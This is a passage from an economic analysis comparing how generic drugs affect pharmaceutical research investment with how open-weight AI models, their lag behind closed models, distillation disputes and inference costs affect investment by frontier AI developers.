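Many biologics may keep their market after protection ends. Lachman Consultants' *AAM Releases Generic and Biosimilar Savings Report for 2024* (2025) repeats the trade group's figure that 90% of biologics losing patents in the next ten years have no biosimilar in development. The group wants rules that make approval cheaper, and a high figure helps its case. The best-selling biologics are much more likely to be copied.

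### The patent cliff of the late 2020s

A patent cliff is the sharp loss of sales that occurs when several important drugs lose protection close together. Drugs with more than $300 billion in revenue will lose protection between 2025 and 2030, according to estimates in American Action Forum's *The Patent Cliff and the Drug Market's Innovation Cycle*. Companies will not lose all of that revenue to copies. The think tank also cites a forecast that losses from expiring patents will exceed $90 billion, after discounts, from 2025 through 2029.

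According to company filings, some drugmakers have a large share of their sales at risk in a single drug. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, a biologic, brought in $29.5 billion in 2024, or 46% of the company's sales, and Merck expects to lose its main US protection in 2028. Bristol Myers Squibb took in $13.3 billion that year from the blood thinner Eliquis, about 28% of its sales, and expects US generics in April 2028.

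Medicare's negotiated prices could reduce some of this income before copies arrive. American Action Forum notes that they can take effect nine years after approval for chemical drugs and 13 years for biologics. The think tank opposes the policy because it shortens a drug's most profitable period. But companies know these dates in advance too, so Merck has had years to look for drugs that could replace Keytruda's sales.

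## Do drug companies cut research when generics arrive?

A company whose drug is about to face generic competition can cut its research, move it to other diseases, buy drugs developed elsewhere, or release new versions of the old drug. Economists can track these choices much more closely than those of Sun or Microsoft, because commercial databases record the owner and stage of most drugs in development. Drug companies start fewer projects in treatment areas where generics compete with them. But the total number of new projects kept rising in the years with the best data, and some companies responded to the threat of generics by starting more.

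### Fewer new projects where generics are strong

Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014), in *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, followed drug companies in the US market from 1998 to 2010. The results below come from their 2022 revision. They sorted drugs into 126 treatment areas, such as beta blockers or cholesterol drugs, and counted the new compounds each company brought into early development in each area every year. Early development means laboratory and animal tests or Phase 1 trials, the first trials in people. They counted compounds rather than patents because companies often file patents long before anyone knows whether a compound works.

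A company's exposure to generics in an area is the number of generic doses sold there divided by the sum of those doses and the company's own branded doses. If generics sell 80 million doses and the company sells 20 million branded doses, its exposure is 0.8. In the main estimate, a company whose exposure rose by 10%, say from 0.50 to 0.55, started 6.7% fewer early projects in that area the next year. The number of first-in-class compounds, the most novel kind, fell by 6.0%, so companies were cutting more than imitations of existing drugs.

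That figure describes one company. For a whole treatment area, a 10% rise in generic competition lowered early projects by only about 1.1%, and the result was statistically weak. Much of the gap arises because average exposure was 0.54 for companies but 0.12 for areas, so a 10% rise is more than five percentage points for a typical company and about one point for a typical area. For an equal rise of five points, the estimates imply a fall of about 6% for a company and 5% for an area, though the two measures may not be exactly comparable.

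Meanwhile, the total number of new compounds in early development rose. Companies seem to have moved their research from areas with many generics to areas with fewer, whereas Ball expects less investment in AI overall. But the total might have risen faster without generics, so they may still have reduced research overall.

Generics had almost no effect on research at the quarter of companies with the most launches in an area in recent years, so the other companies accounted for nearly all of the decline. Branstetter and colleagues take recent launches as a sign of strong research. But a company that has just launched a drug also has years of protected sales ahead of it, so it may have continued its research because it had more income from that area rather than because its scientists were better.

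### Were those companies failing anyway?

A company's exposure depends partly on its own sales. Suppose generic sales stay at 80 million doses while the company's fall from 20 million to 5 million because its scientists have found nothing new for years. Its exposure then rises from 0.80 to 0.94. The company will also have few new projects, so it will look as if generics reduced its research.

Branstetter and colleagues tried to rule this out by accounting for each company's size, recent launches, abandoned drugs and projects in later trials. They also used 6.5 million medical papers to estimate how much relevant new science each area had. The main estimate hardly changed. They found no significant effect on projects already in Phase 2 or 3 trials. This fits the idea that companies respond to generics by starting fewer projects, since they usually finish trials they have already paid for.

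They also looked at generic competition that came from patent challenges. These challenges rose from one in 1994 to 230 in 2010, largely because court decisions, FDA policy and a 2003 law made them more attractive. Those changes had little to do with how well any one company's research was going. Using only the part of generic competition that challenges could predict, they found that a 10% rise in competition lowered a company's early projects by 12.5% or 13.9%, depending on which other factors they accounted for. Another method, which also accounted for the company's projects in the previous year, gave 3.0% or 3.6%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

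### Are there fewer problems left to solve?

Generics accumulate in areas of medicine that already have effective drugs. Doctors have good, cheap drugs for high cholesterol and stomach acid, for example, so a new one has to be much better to win many patients. A company might leave such an area because few medical problems remain, even if the old drugs were still expensive. Its departure would then be weak evidence about how cheap copies affect the reward for research.

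Branstetter and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations, because nobody has a consistent measure of unmet medical need and they expect both need and prices to fall as generics spread. So they don't treat the decline in projects as a loss to society, since it could be a sensible move towards diseases that still lack good treatments.

One of their tests compared companies in the same treatment area in the same year, which removes anything that affects all of them equally, including how many patients in the area lack a good drug. More exposed companies still started fewer projects, about 4% fewer for a 10% rise in exposure. But the areas are broad, so unmet need could still differ between companies in the same area. For example, one maker of heart drugs might specialize in a condition that generics treat well, and another in a condition that they don't.

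Another test looked at drugs for epilepsy, depression and psychosis, where doctors are reluctant to switch a patient who is doing well to a different drug just because it is cheaper. Generics had no significant effect on early research in these areas, but they had a clear negative effect in areas such as infections and cholesterol, where doctors switch patients more readily. This suggests that companies cut research where generics take their customers. However, existing drugs also fail many people with depression or epilepsy, so the unmet-need explanation predicts the same pattern.

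A successful patent challenge comes closer to separating the two explanations, because it changes the medicine's price but not the medicine. The large estimates based on patent challenges therefore suggest that price itself matters. These estimates aren't conclusive, since generic makers choose which drugs to challenge and prefer those with high sales, which are often drugs that work well.

### A shift towards biologics

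Biologics offered companies a way to avoid generics. Copies of biologics, called biosimilars, had no practical route to the US market during the study period, and the first one went on sale there in 2015. Branstetter and colleagues found that as a company's exposure to generics rose, it started fewer chemical projects and more biologic ones in the same treatment area. The shift was larger in the three broad groups of drugs with the most biologic research.

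This is some of the best evidence that companies were responding to copying. If a disease no longer needed new drugs, a company would have little reason to develop a biologic for it either. New biologics may have helped patients whom chemical drugs hadn't helped, so medical need could still explain part of the shift. But scientific progress alone doesn't easily explain why the companies most exposed to generics shifted the most.

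The study leaves out companies that had no approved drug, many of them small firms working on biologics. Branstetter and colleagues think including them would have made the shift look stronger. They also expected the shift to continue after 2015, because biosimilars are still harder to bring to market than generics.

They warn that this could be wasteful. A chemical drug eventually becomes very cheap, whereas a biologic may stay expensive for much longer. If the law protects biologics better than chemical drugs, a company may choose a biologic even where a chemical drug would treat patients better.

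### What happens to research budgets?

Counts of projects don't show how much companies spend, because a company can start more projects and put less money into each. In *Generic Utilization Rates, Real Pharmaceutical Prices, and Research and Development Expenditures*, Cook, Hunter and Vernon (2010) estimated the effect of generics on research spending across the whole industry. They used US data from 1992 to 2008 to estimate how greater use of generics changed drug prices, then combined the result with earlier studies of how prices affect research spending.

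Their abstract, which the consulting firm NERA also publishes, is confusing. It calls the link between generic use and prices "positive" but gives it as −0.15, meaning that a 10% rise in generic use lowers prices by 1.5%. It then gives the effect on research as 0.090, as if generics increased research. This number should be negative. Earlier studies found that companies do less research when prices fall, so if generics lower prices, they also reduce research. The abstract also argues that the law has come to favor access to existing drugs over incentives for research, which supports this reading.

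A 10% rise in generic use would therefore lower research spending by about 0.9%. Generics rose from 19% of US prescriptions in 1984 to about 70% by the time of the paper. At that rate, research spending would be about 11% lower than it would otherwise have been. This figure is rough because it applies an estimate for small changes to a very large one. As Branstetter and colleagues point out, economy-wide data also make it hard to separate the effect of generics from other changes.

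Individual companies cut research much more sharply after losing protection on an important drug, according to *The Role of Assets In Place* (Higgins, Kronlund and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared large, established companies whose drugs lost protection on schedule between 1999 and 2016 with similar companies that had no such loss at the time. In the two years after generics arrived, the affected companies' revenue was about 20% lower than it would otherwise have been, and their research spending was about 25% lower.

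Higgins and colleagues argue that companies cut research because they were short of money. The expiry date had been known for years, so its arrival should not have changed which projects were worth funding. The companies spent some of their cash and bought back far fewer of their own shares, but this did not make up for the lost income. The largest companies, which can usually borrow more easily, cut research less than a third as much as the others.

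Part of the cut may simply come from companies ending trials of the drug that now faces generics. Companies keep testing a successful drug after launch, for instance to show that it works in another disease. Once generics arrive, generic makers would get most of the benefit of such a trial, so the original maker has good reason to stop. That would lower research spending even at a company with plenty of cash. It is less likely to explain why smaller companies cut so much more, although a single drug may account for more of their research.

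These results are compatible with a rising number of projects across the industry. At any one time, only some companies are losing an important drug to generics, and others can take over the scientists and ideas they let go. But if every leading company lost income at once, there might be no company able to take them over.

### Paying a generic maker to wait

A company whose drug faces generic competition may find it easier to delay that competition than to find a new drug. When a generic maker challenges its patent, the company can settle the lawsuit by paying the challenger to stay out of the market for longer, a practice known as pay-for-delay. In 2006, Solvay agreed to pay Actavis $19 million to $30 million a year, officially for help promoting Solvay's testosterone drug AndroGel. In return, Actavis delayed its generic version until 2015.

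The Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, challenged that deal, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such agreements could violate antitrust law. *Paying off the Competition* (Li, Lo and Thakor, 2021) used the ruling to test how companies behave when it is harder to pay generic makers to delay. These settlements fell from 40 in 2012 to 14 in 2015, while generic makers challenged about as many new drugs as before.

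Li, Lo and Thakor studied 572 listed companies from 2005 to 2016. Before the 2013 ruling, a company that faced a challenge to one of its drugs started 1.13 fewer projects the next year, while the average for all companies in the sample was 2.1 a year. After the ruling, a challenged company started about 1.1 more projects, a change of 2.24. A challenge also led companies to suspend about one extra project the next year before the ruling, but not after it.

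Li and colleagues conclude that paying for delay had been a substitute for research. In a second test, they looked at 60 companies with drugs due to lose their FDA exclusivity between 2013 and 2016. After the ruling, the number of projects these companies started each year rose by about 2.5 relative to other companies. Companies with a drug among the 100 best sellers accounted for nearly all of this relative increase.

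Many of the other companies in that comparison were small, with only a handful of projects, so large drugmakers may have been expanding in those years for reasons unrelated to the ruling. Li and colleagues therefore also compared treatment areas within the same company. New projects increased more in the affected areas, though this evidence was statistically weaker.

The ruling also reduced the number of projects that newcomers started in the areas most exposed to it. Established companies started more, and the total did not change significantly. Newcomers may have seen less reason to invest if their own drugs would face generics sooner, or the established companies' extra research may have put them off.

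Branstetter's data end in 2010, when companies could still pay generic makers to delay their products with little legal risk, so the measured decline may be smaller today. Timing also helps explain why the companies Li studied increased research while those Higgins studied cut it. A patent challenge usually comes years before any generic reaches pharmacies, so the company still has its income and a strong reason to find a replacement. Higgins and colleagues measured what companies did once that income was falling.

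### New versions of old drugs

Some of the new products that drug companies launch after a generic threat were ready long before it. *Competition and New Product Introductions* (Chu, Dasgupta and Ma, 2023) compared 129 US drugs that faced patent challenges between 2010 and 2019 with 338 similar drugs that did not. After a challenge, the originator's chance of launching a new product in a given quarter rose by 2.8 percentage points, from a typical level of 7.1%. A new product could be a new medicine or a different strength or form of an old one.

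The researchers think companies hold back improved products to protect sales of existing ones. In an invented example, an old drug earns $500 million a year. A better version would earn $600 million but replace the old one, so launching it would add only $100 million. If generics are about to cut the old drug's income to $100 million and the new version can still earn $400 million, launching it would add $300 million, so the company has more reason to launch it even though it would earn less in total.

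The increase came mainly from drugs in the same treatment area with new patents on their active substances. Simple changes to dose or form did not increase significantly. Most of the extra products had FDA approval before the challenge, and the launches began within a year, far too soon for a company to discover and test a new medicine. Chu and colleagues therefore show that competition brings finished products to patients sooner, which is useful, but not that it leads to more research.

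Companies also use new versions of a drug to keep generics out. Bokhari and Yan (2023), in *Proliferation and entry deterrence*, studied 430 original drugs sold in Britain between 1996 and 2016, 137 of which eventually faced a competitor selling the same molecule. They found that spreading patients evenly across several versions, such as tablets, capsules and liquids, made a competitor less likely to enter a medium-sized market.

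Splitting a drug's patients among several versions can deter generics only if the market is small enough. Suppose a generic maker needs 50,000 patients to cover its costs. If 90,000 patients take the same tablet, a generic is worth making. If the originator splits them equally among three versions, each has only 30,000 patients, and no single generic is worth making. With 300,000 patients, each version would have 100,000, so a generic of any one of them would still be worth making.

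In large markets, moving nearly all patients to a newer version with its own patents worked better, which left few patients for a generic of the old one. Only 19 of the 430 originators did this. Shire did something similar in the United States in 2001 with Adderall XR, a once-a-day form of its drug for attention disorders. Generics still arrived, but a year later Adderall XR still had 70% of sales of that type of drug by value, and the generics had about 22%.

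The British evidence shows what companies did more clearly than why they did it. In medium-sized markets, once generic makers were free to apply, originators that later faced a competitor launched fewer new versions, while those that never faced one launched more. Bokhari and Yan infer that companies stopped trying to deter competitors once they learned one was coming. But the drugs that attracted competitors may have differed in other ways. A separate test for deterrence also did not support this explanation, although they argue that the test was unsuitable for their data.

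Some drugs lose patients as they get cheaper. Castanheira and colleagues attributed this to a fall in promotion, but new versions of the drugs may also help explain it. *Pharmaceutical Use Following Generic Entry*, a study of US drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, found that use of a drug began to fall two years before generics arrived. Branded reformulations were entering the market and gaining users at about the same time.

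A company can count the cost of developing a new version of a drug as research. Some new versions help patients. Adderall XR, for example, meant children no longer needed a dose at school. But this work costs much less than discovering a medicine and seldom improves on the best treatment available, so most of it is not frontier investment.

### Buying a replacement

Discovering, testing and winning approval for a new medicine often takes more than ten years, so a company that needs income soon may buy a drug already in trials. After the 2013 ruling, acquisitions by the companies most exposed to generics rose by about 0.27 drug projects a year relative to those of other companies, according to Li and colleagues. Only about a third of this increase came from projects in early development. The exposed companies also borrowed more and held less cash, which suggests that they used debt and cash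 reserves to pay for the acquisitions and their own new projects.

Krieger, Li and Thakor found a similar response in *Find and Replace*, a 2018 paper about drugs that lost value because of FDA safety warnings. The affected companies spent more on research, but mainly by acquiring projects from outside. Competitors moved away from the drugs' treatment areas. A safety warning usually comes as a surprise and may reveal a problem with a whole type of drug, so it is only partly comparable to the arrival of generics.

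Merck and Bristol Myers Squibb are buying replacements before their best-selling drugs lose protection. In July 2025, Merck said it planned to save $3 billion a year by the end of 2027, partly by cutting jobs in administration, sales and research, and to reinvest the money in new products and research. That month it also agreed to pay about $10 billion for Verona Pharma, which already had an approved drug for chronic lung disease. In November it agreed to buy Cidara, which was testing a drug to prevent flu, for about $9.2 billion.

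Bristol Myers Squibb bought Karuna, the developer of a new schizophrenia drug, for $14 billion in 2024. Bristol's research spending rose from $9.3 billion in 2023 to $11.2 billion in 2024, but in February 2025 it announced a further $2 billion in annual savings by the end of 2027. Neither company has yet lost US protection for its best seller, so their spending so far shows only how they prepare for the loss of income.

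Acquisitions can make a company's research figures misleading. Merck's reported research spending fell by more than 40%, from $30.5 billion in 2023 to $17.9 billion in 2024, because the 2023 figure included about $17 billion for acquiring or licensing drugs from other companies. Without such deals, its research spending rose slightly. Bristol Myers Squibb reports most of these costs on a separate line, so the two companies' totals are hard to compare.

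The $10 billion that Merck paid for Verona went to Verona's shareholders, so it did not directly fund new experiments. But investors fund small drug companies partly because they hope for such a sale. So a large company that cuts its own laboratories and buys drugs instead may still support research elsewhere, as long as it has the income or credit to keep buying.

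## Can a frontier AI model be copied as code or a drug is?

A generic drug maker copies a molecule that never changes. Linux programmers also had a fairly steady target, because they followed interfaces that the Unix companies had already agreed on. The developer of an open-weight model trains its own model to do the same kinds of work as closed models, rather than reproducing a particular one. By the time it publishes the weights, a company that sells closed models has often released a better one.

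The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score rose from 169 on October 23, 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) to 174 by November 11 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), according to two issues of *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open and closed models since January 2026 at eight points, so the top score rose by more than half that gap in under three weeks.

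A free model has to keep up with the frontier only for customers who want the best model, though. If a free model sorts a company's emails well, a smarter one adds little. The delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model, according to Fortune (2026). For such jobs, the free model is much like a generic drug, and the closed developer has probably lost that income for good. It can replace the income by making its models capable of harder work, which takes months, while a drug company may need ten years to discover a new medicine.

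### Fixing code and retraining a model

A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can trace it to particular lines, change them and send the correction to everyone else. Other programmers can read the change and test it. Thousands of small improvements add up this way. Microsoft, for example, could improve touchscreen support in Chromium without rebuilding the rest of the browser.

Developers can't correct a model's weights one by one, as they can lines of code. Each skill, such as French grammar or arithmetic, depends on a huge number of weights that also affect other skills, so developers change a model by training it further. Two teams that each improve their own copy of a model usually can't just combine their changes, as two programmers can.

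Further training works well for narrow purposes. The programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, according to Fortune, and the startup Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. But making a model better at most things usually takes far more computing and new data. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says people with a released model can "use it but not improve upon it", which is about right for the frontier, though too strong for narrow tasks.

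Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. A follower can therefore get close to the leader for much less money, but still has to pay for a large training run. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, Kimi K2.5's run would cost about $8 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. That is more than the few million dollars needed to copy a simple drug, and the developer has to spend it again for the next model.

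A few developers publish their models' training data and code as well as the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 among the models released this way. Outsiders can find and correct mistakes in the data or code, but someone must pay to retrain the model before anyone benefits. A closed product also includes search, programming tools and the software that connects them to the model. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert argues that no fully open equivalent of the whole system exists yet.

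IBM could cut its spending on operating systems by building on Linux, because Linux kept improving through shared work. A frontier AI company can't skip its next training run by adopting K3, because K3 is already behind. Building on a free model is therefore mainly an option for companies that have stopped trying to lead, and free models remove fewer competitors from the AI race than Chromium removed from browser engine development. The leaders also have little reason to fear that volunteers will suddenly overtake them.

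### How far behind are open models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew because another 29 days passed.

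The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured a much longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring. From the test results, CAISI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question. It assumed that a model's chance of answering correctly is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half when ability equals difficulty. It then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

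Mozilla instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It found that open models lagged by 4.4 months, which means that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity.

| Source | Open models | What the tests cover | Date | Lag |
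|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | General ability | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best at each time | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Best at each time | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
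| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including mathematics and programming | May 2026 | 8 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CAISI thought DeepSeek's reported results made V4 look only about two months behind. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private test, in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions may end up in its training data.

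The gap also varies by task. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind comparisons preferred Kimi K3 to every leading US model for building the visible parts of websites. Eight days later, Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that K3 had scored 32.2% on British and American cybersecurity tests, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Open models may be catching up in cybersecurity. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap there at four to seven months, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found K3.1 Pro about level with an Anthropic model from June.

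Ball's argument depends on how long a closed model stays ahead after its release. Raschka's method can understate that period. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 until a new one scores 120 in January, and an open model scores 101 in March. Raschka would count the open model as two months behind, although nobody has matched the January model yet. Something like this may have happened in 2024. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis, using different tests, found that open models took about seven months, until that December, to roughly match GPT-4o. The problem is smaller for K3.1 Pro, which Raschka considered on par with Fable 5.1.

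None of these measures includes models that companies keep to themselves. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners about two weeks before the public got it, according to Mantell and Stewart, and a company may use a model internally for much longer. Public release dates are the right ones for judging how long a company can earn money from a model, but they understate how far ahead the company is in the race. A laboratory can also use an unreleased model to develop the next one, while outsiders can neither buy it nor train on its answers. However, the laboratory earns nothing from customers for that model in the meantime.

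It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. Mozilla found that the length of the tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. But Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag at three months rather than four, and Lambert expected the gap to grow as the laboratories trained models for specialized work that leaves few traces on the public web. In *Prediction*, Dborin expected an open model at the frontier to be released on December 3, 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

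### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation is the closest thing in AI to copying a finished product. A developer has one model, the teacher, answer many questions, then trains another model, the student, on the answers. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) describes a form in which the student also learns the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so a copier has less information to train on.

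The text is cheap, though. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in July 2026, according to Fortune. At that price, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. Distillation could therefore be worth doing even if it improved the student model only slightly.

Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to make K3, and said it had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection. Park (2026) reports in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios also claimed Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand to get around US export controls. If both accusations are true, Moonshot still needed large amounts of computing even though it distilled Fable.

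Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes the reply and reports that experts also criticized the lack of evidence. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge too and said distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

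Xian's timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but Moonshot could still have used them in the last stage of training, which can be short. It may also have had more time, since by Raschka's count Fable 5 came out around June 9, five weeks before K3. Xian and Raschka may be dating different stages of the release. Kratsios did not publish the information behind his claim, so outsiders can't tell how much Moonshot distilled, if anything.

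Lambert thinks that distillation "helps a bit in quality" but that it doesn't explain how open developers keep up on much smaller budgets. He also expects it to become less useful. Companies increasingly train models as agents, which carry out long tasks in simulated workplaces and get rewards for success. An outsider can buy the agent's answers but can't see the simulated workplaces or training prompts, which now matter more. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that closed companies could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

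The law gives AI developers little protection. Experts cited by Shen said that a model's output is not copyrighted. Closed companies forbid customers to train competing models on it, but these contracts are hard to enforce abroad and don't stop a competitor from reaching the same ability independently. Quartz (2026) mentions legislation in Congress against Chinese companies that distill US models without permission. Even under a strict ban, a developer would have far less time without copies than a drug's originator, which gets about 14 years before generics arrive. That is roughly 80 times as long as the 64 days between the release of Fable 5.1 and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights.

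Distillation reduces the reward for frontier investment, because some of what the leader spends helps its competitors. The leader can protect its income by blocking suspicious accounts, showing customers less of the model's reasoning or delaying a release, but these measures don't improve the next model.

### What free weights cost to run

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 trillion bytes, about ten times the memory of an Nvidia H200, a chip widely used for AI. A company might rent 16 of these chips to leave room for the model's working data. At $3 an hour each, they would cost $48 an hour. If they answer 10,000 requests an hour, each request costs about half a cent, but if they answer 100, each costs 48 cents. Most customers will pay less if they buy answers from a company that keeps its chips busy.

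Any company with enough chips can run the same published weights and sell the answers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, whereas it could push the price of Linux to zero. A closed developer with efficient chips and software can therefore stay competitive even when rival weights are free.

In July 2026, K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and Fable cost $50, according to Fortune. These output prices are a poor guide to the total bill. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach reports spending $7.18 to have K3 rebuild an existing design project. The 82,307 tokens K3 wrote account for about $1.23 of that at list price. Nearly all the rest went to reading 13.64 million tokens of instructions and earlier work, most of them charged at a discount because the system had stored them from previous requests.

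An open and a closed model of similar ability can differ little in price. CAISI listed the token prices of DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model that scored slightly lower. At those prices and with Dubach's token counts, the same job would cost about $1.67 on DeepSeek's model and $1.86 on OpenAI's, a difference of 10%. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, so CAISI also measured the cost of tasks that both models had solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, and the results across all seven ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

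Customers save more by switching from the best closed models. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on an Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. Customers who switch still have to pay for computing, so a closed developer may keep more customers than it would against a product that cost nothing to use.

### What a short lead does to investment

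A short lead reduces what each new model earns but makes the next one more urgent. Suppose again that a company's newest model earns $300 million a month above running costs until a free model matches it. This time, the company can release either two or four models a year, and each release puts it ahead again.

| Cost of each model | Time until a free model matches it | Yearly profit with two models | Yearly profit with four models | Best choice |
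|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 6 months | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | Two |
| $600 million | 3 months | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion | Four |
| $1 billion | 6 months | $1.6 billion | –$0.4 billion | Two |
| $1 billion | 3 months | –$0.2 billion | –$0.4 billion | None |

If a model costs $600 million, halving the lead cuts the company's best possible profit from $2.4 billion to $1.2 billion but raises spending on new models from $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. If a model costs $1 billion, the same change ends investment. Free models could therefore speed up the race for years and then stop it once training became expensive enough.

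The speedup depends on the assumption that the company earns the same $300 million however far ahead it is, like the browser maker with its fixed income per user. If customers pay only for the difference in quality, as in Taylor's model, a rushed AI model that is only slightly better earns less, so releasing four a year is less attractive. AI companies are probably somewhere in between, because many customers pay a fixed monthly subscription while others pay by the token and can switch for each task.

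Anthropic's recent releases fit the faster pattern. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 was out by November 11. That was a week after Moonshot published the weights of a model that matched Fable 5.1. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already scored higher than Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index in October, so Anthropic had reason to hurry even without Moonshot's release.

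## Who pays for free AI models, and will they go on paying?

A company deciding whether to train its next model has to guess how good free models will be while its own is on sale. In the example based on Taylor's model, an upgrade costing 500 gains 600 if the free model stays behind, and 420 if the free model rises to 17 on day 40. If the company puts the chance of that rise at p, it expects to gain 600 − 180p, so it should pay for the upgrade only if p is below about 56%. The company therefore has reason to consider who is likely to pay for the next free model, even if the present one is no threat.

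Investors have to make the same guess. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to US startups in the first half of 2026, according to the Axios article *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Its writer had warned in early 2025 that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for funds that had invested in them. Both companies then released much stronger models and greatly increased their revenue.

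### Nvidia's $26 billion

Early in 2026, The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, citing a securities filing and interviews that Nvidia executives gave to WIRED. The figure probably comes from Nvidia's quarterly report for October 2025, which lists $26 billion of commitments to rent cloud computing, with payments peaking at $6 billion a year in fiscal 2027 and 2028.

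The filing confirms the sum, but the note on these commitments does not mention open models. Nvidia expected to use the computing for research and development and for DGX Cloud, a service it sells to customers. It may also give up or resell some of the capacity. If the executives' statements to WIRED are right, open models will get part of the money, but Nvidia has not published how much.

Nvidia could afford even the whole amount. It had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026. In the previous quarter, it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of its products. At that margin, additional sales of $8 billion a year, about 2% of Nvidia's current annual revenue, would pay for $6 billion of computing.

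Nvidia wants more customers as well as more sales. According to 鲍's *英伟达开源战略升级*, three direct customers supplied 54% of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026, although some of them may be manufacturers or distributors buying for others. Amazon and Google, which run huge data centers, also design their own AI chips. A bank or a government that adapts a free model is more likely to buy or rent standard Nvidia hardware. By training large models, Nvidia's engineers also learn what slows its chips before they design the next ones.

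But Nvidia has little reason to fund the slowdown that Ball predicts. It sells chips for closed models too, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. It would lose sales if free models led the makers of closed models to train less. Its next family of open models, Nemotron 4, is not meant to beat the best closed models, according to *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* (박, 2026). Nvidia announced on December 1 that the first Nemotron 4 model would arrive in early 2027.

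### Meta closes its best model, then opens a version

Until 2025, Meta published the weights of its main models, the Llama models. Quartz reported that Meta launched their successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026 but hoped to open later versions.

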